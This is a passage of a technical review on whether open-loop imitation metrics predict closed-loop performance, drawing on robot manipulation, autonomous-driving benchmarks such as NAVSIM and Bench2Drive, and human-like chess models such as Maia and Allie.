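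This kind of score would probably miss Cowling's frozen arms, because waiting at the rest position isn't a critical segment under any of the three criteria. Huang and colleagues also warn that the score can be misleading when a policy uses a valid approach that isn't in the demonstrations, and that it suits short tasks better than those requiring planning or memory.

### Simulators and learned world models

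In a simulator, the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, so a simulated trial can in principle reproduce failures such as an arm that never starts moving. But the simulated images have to be close enough to the real ones. SIMPLER places a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects, and Li and colleagues also adjusted the simulated arm's colours and motor settings to match the real robot. One policy never succeeded with the original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions.

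Zhou and colleagues found that SIMPLER badly underestimated one policy, which usually succeeded at putting a toy aubergine in a real sink but performed very poorly in the simulated one. They instead automated the real trials, using one learned model to classify each attempt as a success or failure and a separate policy to put the objects back. The results correlated with those of trials run by people at 0.942, and a full day of testing needed about three minutes of human work.

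Some researchers replace the hand-built simulator with a *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras will see after each action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted a video generator for this purpose and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The adapted model ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low. It was less useful for unfamiliar objects, where all the policies did poorly and were hard to tell apart.

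Some world models make policies look too good because they show the robot holding an object it would really have missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this bias by comparing earlier world models with a conventional simulator. A straight line fitted to the results implies that a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own model nearly eliminated the bias. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model trained on a robot's unsupervised play predicted success rates that had a correlation of 0.88 with those in real trials.

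The highest reported correlation, 0.983 across six policies, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), but that test was easier because the world model received the starting image and the full action sequence from each real trial and only had to predict what those actions would lead to. The actions already included the policy's reactions to real events, such as a slipping object. A developer who wants to avoid real trials doesn't have those recordings and must let the policy react to the world model's own images, where a mistake by either one can affect everything that follows.

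## Driving: distance from the human path and closed-loop results

Driving researchers have large archives of recorded drives but can rarely test an unfinished model on public roads. Most compare the model's planned path with a recorded one, let it drive in a simulator, or do both. Studies that did both have found everything from no relationship between the two results to a close one.

### Displacement error and driving scores

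Most current driving models output a plan, which is a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A separate controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. *Displacement error* is the distance between the planned positions and the ones the human driver reached. Averaged over the $T$ steps of a plan, it is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert,$$

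where $\hat{y}_t$ is the planned position and $y_t$ the recorded one. A plan that stays one metre behind the human's position has an average error of 1 m. So does a plan that runs one metre to the left of it, even if a parked van is there.

Closed-loop driving scores combine progress with penalties for mistakes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the score used by Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$.

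### Equal error, different driving

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering models in CARLA and tested each at 11 points during training. The models learned to imitate an automated driver that knew the map and the position of every vehicle. In a town that was not in the training data, two of the models had the same mean squared steering error (0.0066), but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

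Across the better half of the models, the correlation between squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Leaving out the worse half probably weakened it, since correlations tend to shrink when the models are more alike. The magnitude rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 with images from two side cameras. These cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that had turned off its line. To score well on them, a model had to predict steering that would bring the car back.

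Using a different error measure also strengthened the correlation, even with only the front camera. It was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for whether the model chose left, straight or right correctly. It was 0.64 for a third measure, which counted the predictions that missed by more than a set fraction of the recorded angle. Codevilla and colleagues then used error to choose between training settings, such as network depth or the amount of data. The third measure identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, and squared error did so in 6.

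They also expected steady errors to matter more than alternating ones, because steering slightly left for several seconds takes the car off the road, while steering slightly left and then slightly right makes it weave. But adding up the errors over successive steps, weighted by speed, did not improve the correlation. In *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) used equations of vehicle motion to calculate the path that a model's throttle, steering and brake commands would produce, then compared it with the path from the recorded commands. This path error was more closely related to success in simulation than errors in the individual commands were.

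Another problem with real recordings is that most driving is easy to predict. Codevilla and colleagues tested three existing models on dashboard videos, where the options were to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The weakest and strongest models were right 78.0% and 83.3% of the time overall. Both were right about 90% of the time on straight stretches, but only 32.4% and 50.7% of the time on turns.

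### Shortcuts that earn good scores

A model can often predict a human's path without using the camera. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and in 99 of 100 recordings the driver continues at the same speed. In the other, the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian. A model that extrapolates the car's speed and heading is exactly right 99 times. In the braking case, its predicted position after three seconds is 13.5 m too far forward. Its average error at three seconds is 0.135 m, which is lower than the error of a model that brakes for the pedestrian but is always 0.2 m off.

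Wang and colleagues recount a similar result on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. In a 2024 critique, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best displacement errors using only the car's own speed and acceleration. A year earlier, Dauner and colleagues had found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving on nuPlan, a benchmark with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The top open-loop entry in nuPlan's 2023 competition drove poorly in closed loop.

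Copying the previous action is another shortcut. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, which is 300 frames at 10 frames per second. A model that repeats the last action is right on every frame except the one where the driver pulls away. But when the model drives, the last action is its own, so braking leads to more braking and, like Cowling's robot arms, the car may never start moving. A developer can't prevent this just by withholding the previous action, because the model may infer it from the car's speed or from earlier images. Researchers call the general problem *causal confusion*, which means that the model relies on something that accompanies the driver's decision in the recordings but isn't the reason for it.

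### Judging plans by rules

NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, addresses part of this problem by no longer measuring distance from the human path. It takes a plan made from one recorded moment, works out where the car would go over the next four seconds, and checks the result against rules. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the total is

$$\text{collisions} \times \text{road area} \times \frac{5 \times \text{time to collision} + 2 \times \text{comfort} + 5 \times \text{progress}}{12}.$$

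The first measure is 1 if the car causes no collision, and the second is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Violating either can reduce the whole score to zero. A plan that differs from the human's can still get a full score, so the score doesn't measure per-step agreement. The test is still open-loop because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

The rules make extrapolation less rewarding. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues list a NAVSIM score of 20.6 out of 100 for continuing at constant velocity, 65.6 for a network that receives only the car's own state, and 83.8 for a model with cameras. The network without cameras still scored 93.0 on avoiding collisions, so a four-second plan rarely requires reacting to another vehicle.

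Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods that had been through both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. These are the rank correlations with the closed-loop driving score:

| NAVSIM measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error across seven methods, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. Neither correlation is reliably different from zero. The method with the lowest displacement error had the second-worst driving score.

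All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. The collision scores were too similar to distinguish the methods well, so the 0.45 doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant. The test also misses some dangerous plans. If a car cuts in front of another vehicle, NAVSIM keeps the other vehicle on its recorded path, but in real traffic it might brake or swerve.

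One method, SafeDrive, had the best results on all three safety measures but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow. That explanation is doubtful, because they say elsewhere that the scoring protocol behind these eight results reports speed separately, and because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the methods that beat it. A single model's driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs, and the eight methods differ in their networks, sensors and training data. With so few methods, the figure of 0.90 is encouraging but imprecise.

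### Turns that succeed on paper

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested leading models on 269 junction turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets. Four released models had similar scores on the second version of NAVSIM, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of its turns. When the models had to drive the turns in the simulators, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. A replay of the human's drive passed 88–100%.

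NAVSIM did not reveal the problem because it tests models in or near situations that the human driver reached. Gao and colleagues measured how often the point two seconds ahead on one of the models' plans was more than a metre from the human path. Inside junctions, this happened on 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and on 12% when the model had driven the car to its current position.

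Small errors in heading caused many of the failures. In 88 turns that three models had passed, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees on the spot as it entered the junction. Rotating it towards each model's weaker side made 22 of the turns fail. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused only 1 failure in 176 attempts. In 71 failed turns, they also rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. Displacement error would hardly register a heading error at first, since rotating on the spot does not change the car's position.

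Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model, first on recordings and later with DAgger, which also trained it on situations it had reached itself. Its pass rate in the simulator used for training rose from 19% to 51% and then to 76%. Without the examples from its own driving, the final pass rate was 9 points lower in that simulator and 14 and 15 points lower in the two others.

Artificial disturbances were less useful. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the car off its line and trained the model on the car's return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data, but it did not pass more ordinary turns in any of the simulators. Recordings with added disturbances may therefore still leave out the deviations that a model produces by itself.

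### Closer plans and worse drives

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model called VaVAM's plans were from the human path as it drove in HUGSIM, one of these simulators. The median distance was 1.2 m in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that reached the end of the route.

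The comparison shows that a developer couldn't have identified the failed drives by looking for plans far from the human path. It covers only one model on a few dozen scenes, and it doesn't show that staying close to the human path causes collisions. A collision ends the drive early, while a car that keeps going has more time to get ahead of the recorded driver or fall behind, which adds distance without doing any harm. The comparison did not adjust for drive length.

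An experiment from the same study is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues kept the end point of each plan but smoothed the positions leading to it, so that the plan no longer required impossible accelerations or sudden turns. The average displacement error of VaVAM's plans fell by 3 cm, while its closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For another model, UniAD, displacement error rose by 3 cm, but the closed-loop score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

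Part of the gain came from comfort, which counts towards the HUGSIM score. On the full test set, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. But the smoothing also more than doubled VaVAM's score in AlpaSim, a simulator that doesn't score comfort. There, the share of drives with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, but the share that left the road rose slightly.

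In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also left the driving model unchanged. They adjusted its plans to make more progress and avoid other road users, and added a braking rule. The model's Bench2Drive score rose from 42.26 to 55.89, and collisions fell from 117 to 97. A displacement error computed from the original plans would not change.

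### Updates to a deployed model

Developers also use open-loop tests to decide whether an updated model is good enough to replace the current one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, simulated this by training two existing planners on seven new groups of human driving data, one group after another. They then compared each updated planner with the original. One planner, PlanTF, gave these results in the main series of updates:

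| Version of PlanTF | Displacement error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.56 m | 0.528 |
| All weights retrained | 5.49 m | 0.258 |
| Small added modules trained | 4.84 m | 0.378 |
| Modules, with limits on how they could change | 4.21 m | 0.406 |
| Modules, with some old examples repeated | 3.03 m | 0.454 |

Among the four updates, those with lower displacement error always drove better. But the best update drove worse than the original, even though its error was lower. A developer could have used displacement error to pick the best update, but not to decide whether to release it.

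The same thing happened across all 12 PlanTF runs, which varied the order of the data and the random seed. Changes in displacement error ranked the runs much as changes in the closed-loop score did (a rank correlation of 0.77). Yet a rule to release any update that reduced displacement error would have approved 6 of the 12, as would a similar rule based on eight-second plans. Every approved update scored below the original in closed loop. The drop was statistically clear for only three, partly because the main closed-loop test had 64 scenarios. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, all four updates in the table again scored below the original.

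Displacement error was also a poor guide to results in individual scenarios. Li and colleagues found that, among scenarios the original PlanTF had passed, the updated versions failed 34% of those where displacement error had improved and 42% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Open-loop displacement error did rise sharply in all four runs where the other planner, Diffusion Planner, became drastically worse. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to catch such collapses and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release a planner.

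### Waymo's scaling results

The best evidence in favour of open-loop scores comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of a single design on 447,000 hours of driving by people. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and the largest training run used more than 100 times as much computation as the smallest. Each model predicted the next movement of up to eight road users from a fixed list of options, much as a language model chooses its next word. Log loss and displacement error on held-out recordings both fell steadily as computation increased.

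The researchers then gave models from this series a route to follow and let them drive in 30-second simulations, with some of the other road users able to react. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. They tuned the models to be about equally assertive, so that a cautious style would not distort the comparison. The number of failures followed the curve

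$$\text{failures} = a\,C^{b} + K,$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain however much computation they used. A curve of this shape (a power law plus a constant) means that each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the avoidable failures. If the first increase cut them from 400 to 200, the next would cut them to 100.

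Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law. Their definition of failure also favours agreement with the human, because a car fails if it drives much faster or slower than the recorded driver, even if it drives safely.

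### Scaling one design and comparing several

The Waymo models shared a design, a training loss, a dataset and a method for choosing a plan. When only the amount of computation changes, a model usually improves in most situations, so its average error is a reasonable guide to its error in the important situations. But models with different designs can make their errors in different situations.

Suppose turns make up 5% of the recorded frames. A small model has an average error of 1 m on straight roads and 4 m in turns, and a larger model of the same design halves both. The larger model has the lower overall average (0.575 m against 1.15 m) and is also better in turns. With two different designs, one model might have average errors of 0.5 m on straight roads and 6 m in turns, and the other 0.8 m and 2 m. The first has the lower overall average (0.775 m against 0.86 m) but three times the error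 in turns.

Designs also differ in their use of shortcuts, the smoothness of their plans and the controllers that carry them out. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues credit Waymo with showing that the relationship does not hold across designs, but Waymo tested only one design.

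Distance from the human path doesn't always track closed-loop results, even among planners that share a design, as PlanTF's updates show. Those updates changed the training data and how the planner learned from it, while Waymo kept both the same. Waymo's result also doesn't show whether log loss can identify the better of two models trained with equal computation. That matters because the developer already knows how much computation went into each model, as with the number of demonstrations in Cowling's robot experiments.

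### Adding reinforcement learning

More data and computation may do little to improve a model's driving in situations that human drivers rarely get into. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2022) proposes combining imitation with reinforcement learning to make driving models more robust in hard scenarios. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise in a simulator and learn from the results, including how to avoid a collision that no recording contains.

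*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone on Waymo's public recordings, excluding scenes with traffic lights. Both models improved in closed loop with more data, but the imitation model's gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement-learning model used at most 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. At least in this simulator, a model achieved more by learning from its own driving than by training on more human examples.

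Both models still had weaknesses that their average scores did not reveal. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's predictions about nearby vehicles from its internal activity. In near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle often appeared in this activity too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside the network, the plan they decoded from it often became safer.

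## Chess: move-matching accuracy and playing strength

Closed-loop tests are easier to run in chess than in driving, because many people are willing to play against a program. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) add that chess is useful for studying imitation because websites record enormous numbers of human moves and every player has a rating.

The game records came from Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games. The average rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% (a draw counts as half a win). A researcher can measure how often a model picks the moves that 1500-rated players chose, then let it play people with that rating and see whether it scores 50%. A model that scores 75% plays better than the people it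 imitates, so it imitates them less well than a model that scores 50%.

In programs that don't learn from people, move-matching accuracy and playing strength are only weakly related. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to looking 1, 5 or 15 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). These versions matched 39.1%, 35.4% and 41.1% of the moves of 1900-rated players. Versions limited to 11, 13 and 15 half-moves had almost the same accuracy, although they differed considerably in strength. The same is true of Go. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that KataGo, an engine that can beat any human, matched at most 43% of professional players' moves, while a network trained on professional games matched 57.8%.

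### Four models of human players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks. They trained each one on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Each network is most accurate on players in its own band or slightly above it, where it matches about half their moves.

Because the nine networks are independent, their predictions can vary erratically with rating. They may predict that players handle a position well at 1300, badly at 1400 and well again at 1500. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

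*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million games. Allie treats a game like a text, using the moves so far to predict the next one. It also predicts how long a person would think about that move and who will win. It represents a player's rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for 500 and one for 3000, so it can handle ratings that have few games in its training data. For a 1500-rated player, the blend is 60% the first vector and 40% the second. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses a similar blend.

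The table gives the accuracy of all four on the positions that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set aside for testing:

| Model | How it takes account of ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Separate network for each band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 11 categories for each player | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | Blend of two vectors | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Blend of two vectors | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues report no games between Maia-3 and people, so its playing strength against rated humans is unknown. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses the same network design but learns by playing against itself, achieved the rating gains and tournament victories reported in the same paper.

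### What the accuracy tests leave out

The test behind these figures omits each player's first five moves, because people often memorise them, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because people then play hastily and less predictably. A model that plays a whole game has to make both kinds of move. Players also make their worst mistakes under time pressure, as Dziwniel and Lu's results on clock times showed.

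All the test positions come from games between people, so they can't be used to measure how well a model handles positions that people rarely reach. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie on games made of random legal moves. When the king was in check, Allie gave illegal moves a total probability of 0.2% in human games and 4.1% in random games. It was therefore less reliable at following the rules in the random games, though it would seldom reach such positions by itself.

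A model can also match more human moves without getting better at chess. Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 matched 54.0% of moves when it saw only the current position and 55.4% when it also saw the previous seven. Apart from a few rules about castling, en passant and repetition, the best move doesn't depend on how the position arose. The earlier positions probably help by showing what the player is planning and what kinds of mistakes they make. Most of the improvement was at low ratings, where players are least consistent.

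### How a model can outplay the people it imitates

Jacob and colleagues observe that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they learned from, at least when they nearly always choose their most likely move. This is because choosing the most common move works like a majority vote.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the good move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes. An accurate model gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. If it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the good move 40% of the time, just as the players do. If it always picks the most likely move, it finds the good move every time. Its top-choice accuracy is still only 40%, because it disagrees with the 60 players who made mistakes.

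A setting called the *sampling temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most likely moves. At temperature $T$, it chooses a move whose original probability is $p$ with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}},$$

where the sum covers all the moves. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ the good move in the example gets $0.4^2/(0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2)$, or about 73%, and close to $T = 0$ it gets almost 100%. Lowering the temperature never changes which move is most likely, so it leaves top-choice accuracy exactly as it was, however much it improves the model's play.

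The vote removes only mistakes that differ from player to player. If the 60 players had all made the same mistake, that mistake would be the most likely move. A model that always picked the most likely move would then never play the good move, although 40% of the players did.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when such a model can beat every player in its training data. The theory assumes that each player contributes equally to the data in every position. A perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 then earns the average of the players' rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature it can, for instance if the players are strong in different positions. Suppose one player always finds the right move in openings but guesses evenly among four moves, one of them right, in endgames, while another does the opposite. If openings and endgames are equally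 common, each player is right 62.5% of the time. In both phases, the combined data gives the right move a probability of 62.5% and each wrong move 12.5%, so a model that picks the most likely move is always right.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory with three chess models, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on. The researchers suggest this is because the stronger players' mistakes were less varied, and they found less variety in those players' moves in common positions. They estimated the ratings from games against Stockfish rather than people, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

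For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but much of that came from large gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that a weak player may play reasonably until one serious mistake decides the game. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that their models improved by making fewer errors, which is not evidence that the models can find ideas beyond the reach of human experts.

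### Why strong players are harder to imitate

The top Maia network, by contrast, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, but Jacob and colleagues rated it hundreds of points below them. Each Maia network is stronger than the one trained on the next lower rating band, but the gap between the networks is much smaller than the gap between the players. Go programs that only imitate people had likewise not got beyond a middling expert level, even when they learned from the games of the world's best players.

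Monroe and colleagues' account of prediction errors helps explain the difference. Weak players choose moves simply but inconsistently, so accuracy in predicting them seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves depend on sophisticated reasoning that a model may fail to reproduce. Making the network larger improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

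Strong players reason largely by working out what will happen several moves ahead. A network that chooses a move in one step has to estimate the result of that calculation. A majority vote can remove errors in the data when most of them are random, but it can't supply a calculation that the network can't do.

### Allie with and without search

Allie is the best case for comparing accuracy and strength, because Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured both for several versions of the same model. Their systems played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the opponents into 200-point bands, $B$, and defined the *skill calibration error* for each band as

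$$\text{SCE}(B) = |\text{rating at which the model performed} - \text{average rating of its opponents}|.$$

The model's performance rating was calculated from its score. A score of 50% means it performed at its opponents' level, 75% means 193 points above it, and 11% means about 350 points below. An error of zero in every band would mean the model was an even match for everyone it played.

The basic version of Allie sets its rating input to the opponent's rating and samples a move from its predicted probabilities. The other versions use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Allie's predictions determine which moves the search tries and how it judges the positions they lead to, so these versions still learn only from human games. One version always explores 50 continuations. The *adaptive* version also averages 50, but explores more in positions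 where Allie predicts a person would think longer.

| System | Accuracy | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, but it raised performance against the strongest players by 392 rating points, equivalent to going from scoring about 11% against them to slightly more than half. The two versions with search had the same accuracy, but their performance against these players differed by 210 points. Maia and the basic Allie differed by 4.1 percentage points in accuracy but performed almost identically against the same opponents.

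On average, each system played fewer than 200 games per band, so individual ratings could easily be off by several dozen points, but an error of that size is far too small to explain a gap of 392 points.

The accuracies in the table cover players of all levels, which dilutes any effect on experts' moves. For players rated 2300 and above, adaptive search predicted moves better than the basic Allie. But fixed search was almost exactly as accurate as adaptive search, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the much stronger one.

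Random sampling explains part of the basic version's weakness, since it sometimes picks a move to which Allie assigns a low probability. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set the rating input to 2500 and always played the most likely move, performance against the strongest players rose from 2136 to 2260, still far below 2500.

### How 0.2 percentage points can hide so much

Accuracy reflects only the net change in matches, which can be tiny even if search changes many moves. Suppose the basic model matches the human's move in 557 of 1,000 positions, and search changes the model's choice in 60 of the 1,000. If 22 of those changes gain a match, 20 lose one, and 18 replace one non-matching move with another, accuracy rises from 55.7% to 55.9%.

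Now suppose 15 of the 60 changes replace a blunder with a sound move. That is 15 fewer blunders per 1,000 moves, or about 0.6 fewer in a 40-move game. One blunder is often enough to lose against an expert, so the change could affect the result of a large share of games.

These numbers are invented, but players' comments suggest that rare blunders were a real problem. In a survey after the games, players repeatedly mentioned that Allie blundered late. One player rated 2038, who faced the version without search, wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". Yet Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves increases over a game and is highest near the end.

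Both observations can be true because many late positions offer few sensible moves, which makes people's choices easy to predict, and the few critical positions where the game is still undecided have little effect on the average. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that accuracy rises with the gap in quality between the best move and the second best, because the best move is then often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. The comments are weaker evidence than the game results, since the players knew they were facing a program and may have been looking for faults.

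Adaptive search probably helps because it calculates more in positions where people need to calculate more. The number of continuations Allie explores is proportional to the predicted human thinking time, and these predictions correlated with the time people took at 0.70. If the average prediction were 3 seconds, for example, Allie would explore 50 continuations in a typical position, 10 in a position with a prediction of 0.6 seconds, and 200 in one with a prediction of 12 seconds. Fixed search does the same total amount of calculation but does as much for an obvious recapture as for a difficult decision.

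### Does better play mean less human play?

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added tree search to Maia, its move-matching accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points, so they left search out. Jacob and colleagues replied that search can make a program play both better and more like a person, provided it stays close enough to the moves people would choose.

At each position, their search next tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

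$$Q(a) + c \cdot p(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a) + 1},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations that began with that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The imitation model gives the move a probability of $p(a)$. The search has made $N$ visits to moves from this position so far, and $n(a)$ of them were to this move. When it finishes, the program prefers the move it has tried most often. The constant $c$ sets how much the human-like probabilities count.

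Suppose people play move A with a probability of 0.6, but it loses material and has a $Q$ of −0.2. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and a $Q$ of 0.3. After 49 visits, 20 to A and 10 to B, a search with $c = 10$ gives A a score of 1.8 and B about 1.6, so it visits A next. With $c = 1$, the scores are 0 and about 0.4, so it visits B.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of $c$, with 50 continuations per move. In chess they used the Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999, and in Go the network trained on professional games. The win rates come from 1,000 games per setting against the same network without search, with moves sampled at temperature 1:

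| Setting | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| $c = 10$ | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| $c = 5$ | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| $c = 2$ | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| $c = 1$ | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| $c = 0.5$ | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With $c = 1$, search made both networks match human moves more accurately, and the programs with search won over 90% of the games. In chess, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points and the win rate was 92.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 430 rating points. At $c = 0.5$, the programs became even stronger but matched fewer human moves than without search. Strength and accuracy therefore traded off only when the search gave too little weight to the human-like probabilities.

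Search looks slightly less beneficial when measured by log loss than by accuracy. The chess network's log loss fell from 1.440 without search to 1.418 with search at $c = 2$, but at $c = 1$ it was about the same as without search.

The gains in accuracy were larger where people plan more. Search added at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, compared with 1.1 for those around 1900. For the stronger group, it added about 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2 in the longest games tested. This supports the explanation that search reproduces some of the calculation that strong players do. However, Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, and results against the same network without search may overstate how much search helps against other opponents. Allie's later results against rated humans are better evidence that the improvement in strength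 is real.

### When the demonstrator is an engine

Accuracy may be a better guide to strength when the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks to predict the moves of Leela Chess Zero, which searches hundreds of positions before each move, and then had the networks play one another without search. They matched 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.5% and 58.5% of Leela's moves. Their ratings relative to the first network were 0, −4, 40 and 83, give or take 18 points. Except for the first two networks, whose ratings were too close to separate, the more accurate network was always stronger.

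Leela's moves are nearly always good, so matching more of them nearly always means playing more good moves, whereas an extra match with an 1100-rated player may well be a blunder. The four networks also had similar designs and learned from the same games, much like Waymo's driving models, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Four networks are too few to show how far the relationship between move-matching accuracy and playing strength extends.

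### What a model can still do when imitating a weak player

A model that blunders like a beginner may have missed a threat, or it may have detected the threat and still predicted the beginner's move. In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested which was true of Maia-2. They could change its rating input while keeping the position and network the same, and so compare its choices and internal activity at different ratings.

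Researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting but chose the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that. A move counted as a blunder if it reduced the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

First, they trained simple classifiers (*linear probes*) to detect 172 features of the position from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. The information about threats was therefore present even when Maia-2 made moves that ignored them.

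A probe can detect information that is useless for choosing a move, so Jiao and colleagues also retrained the network's output layer, leaving everything else unchanged. This layer turns the final internal activity into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. On new positions of the same kind, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. With the rating set between 1800 and 1999, it rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

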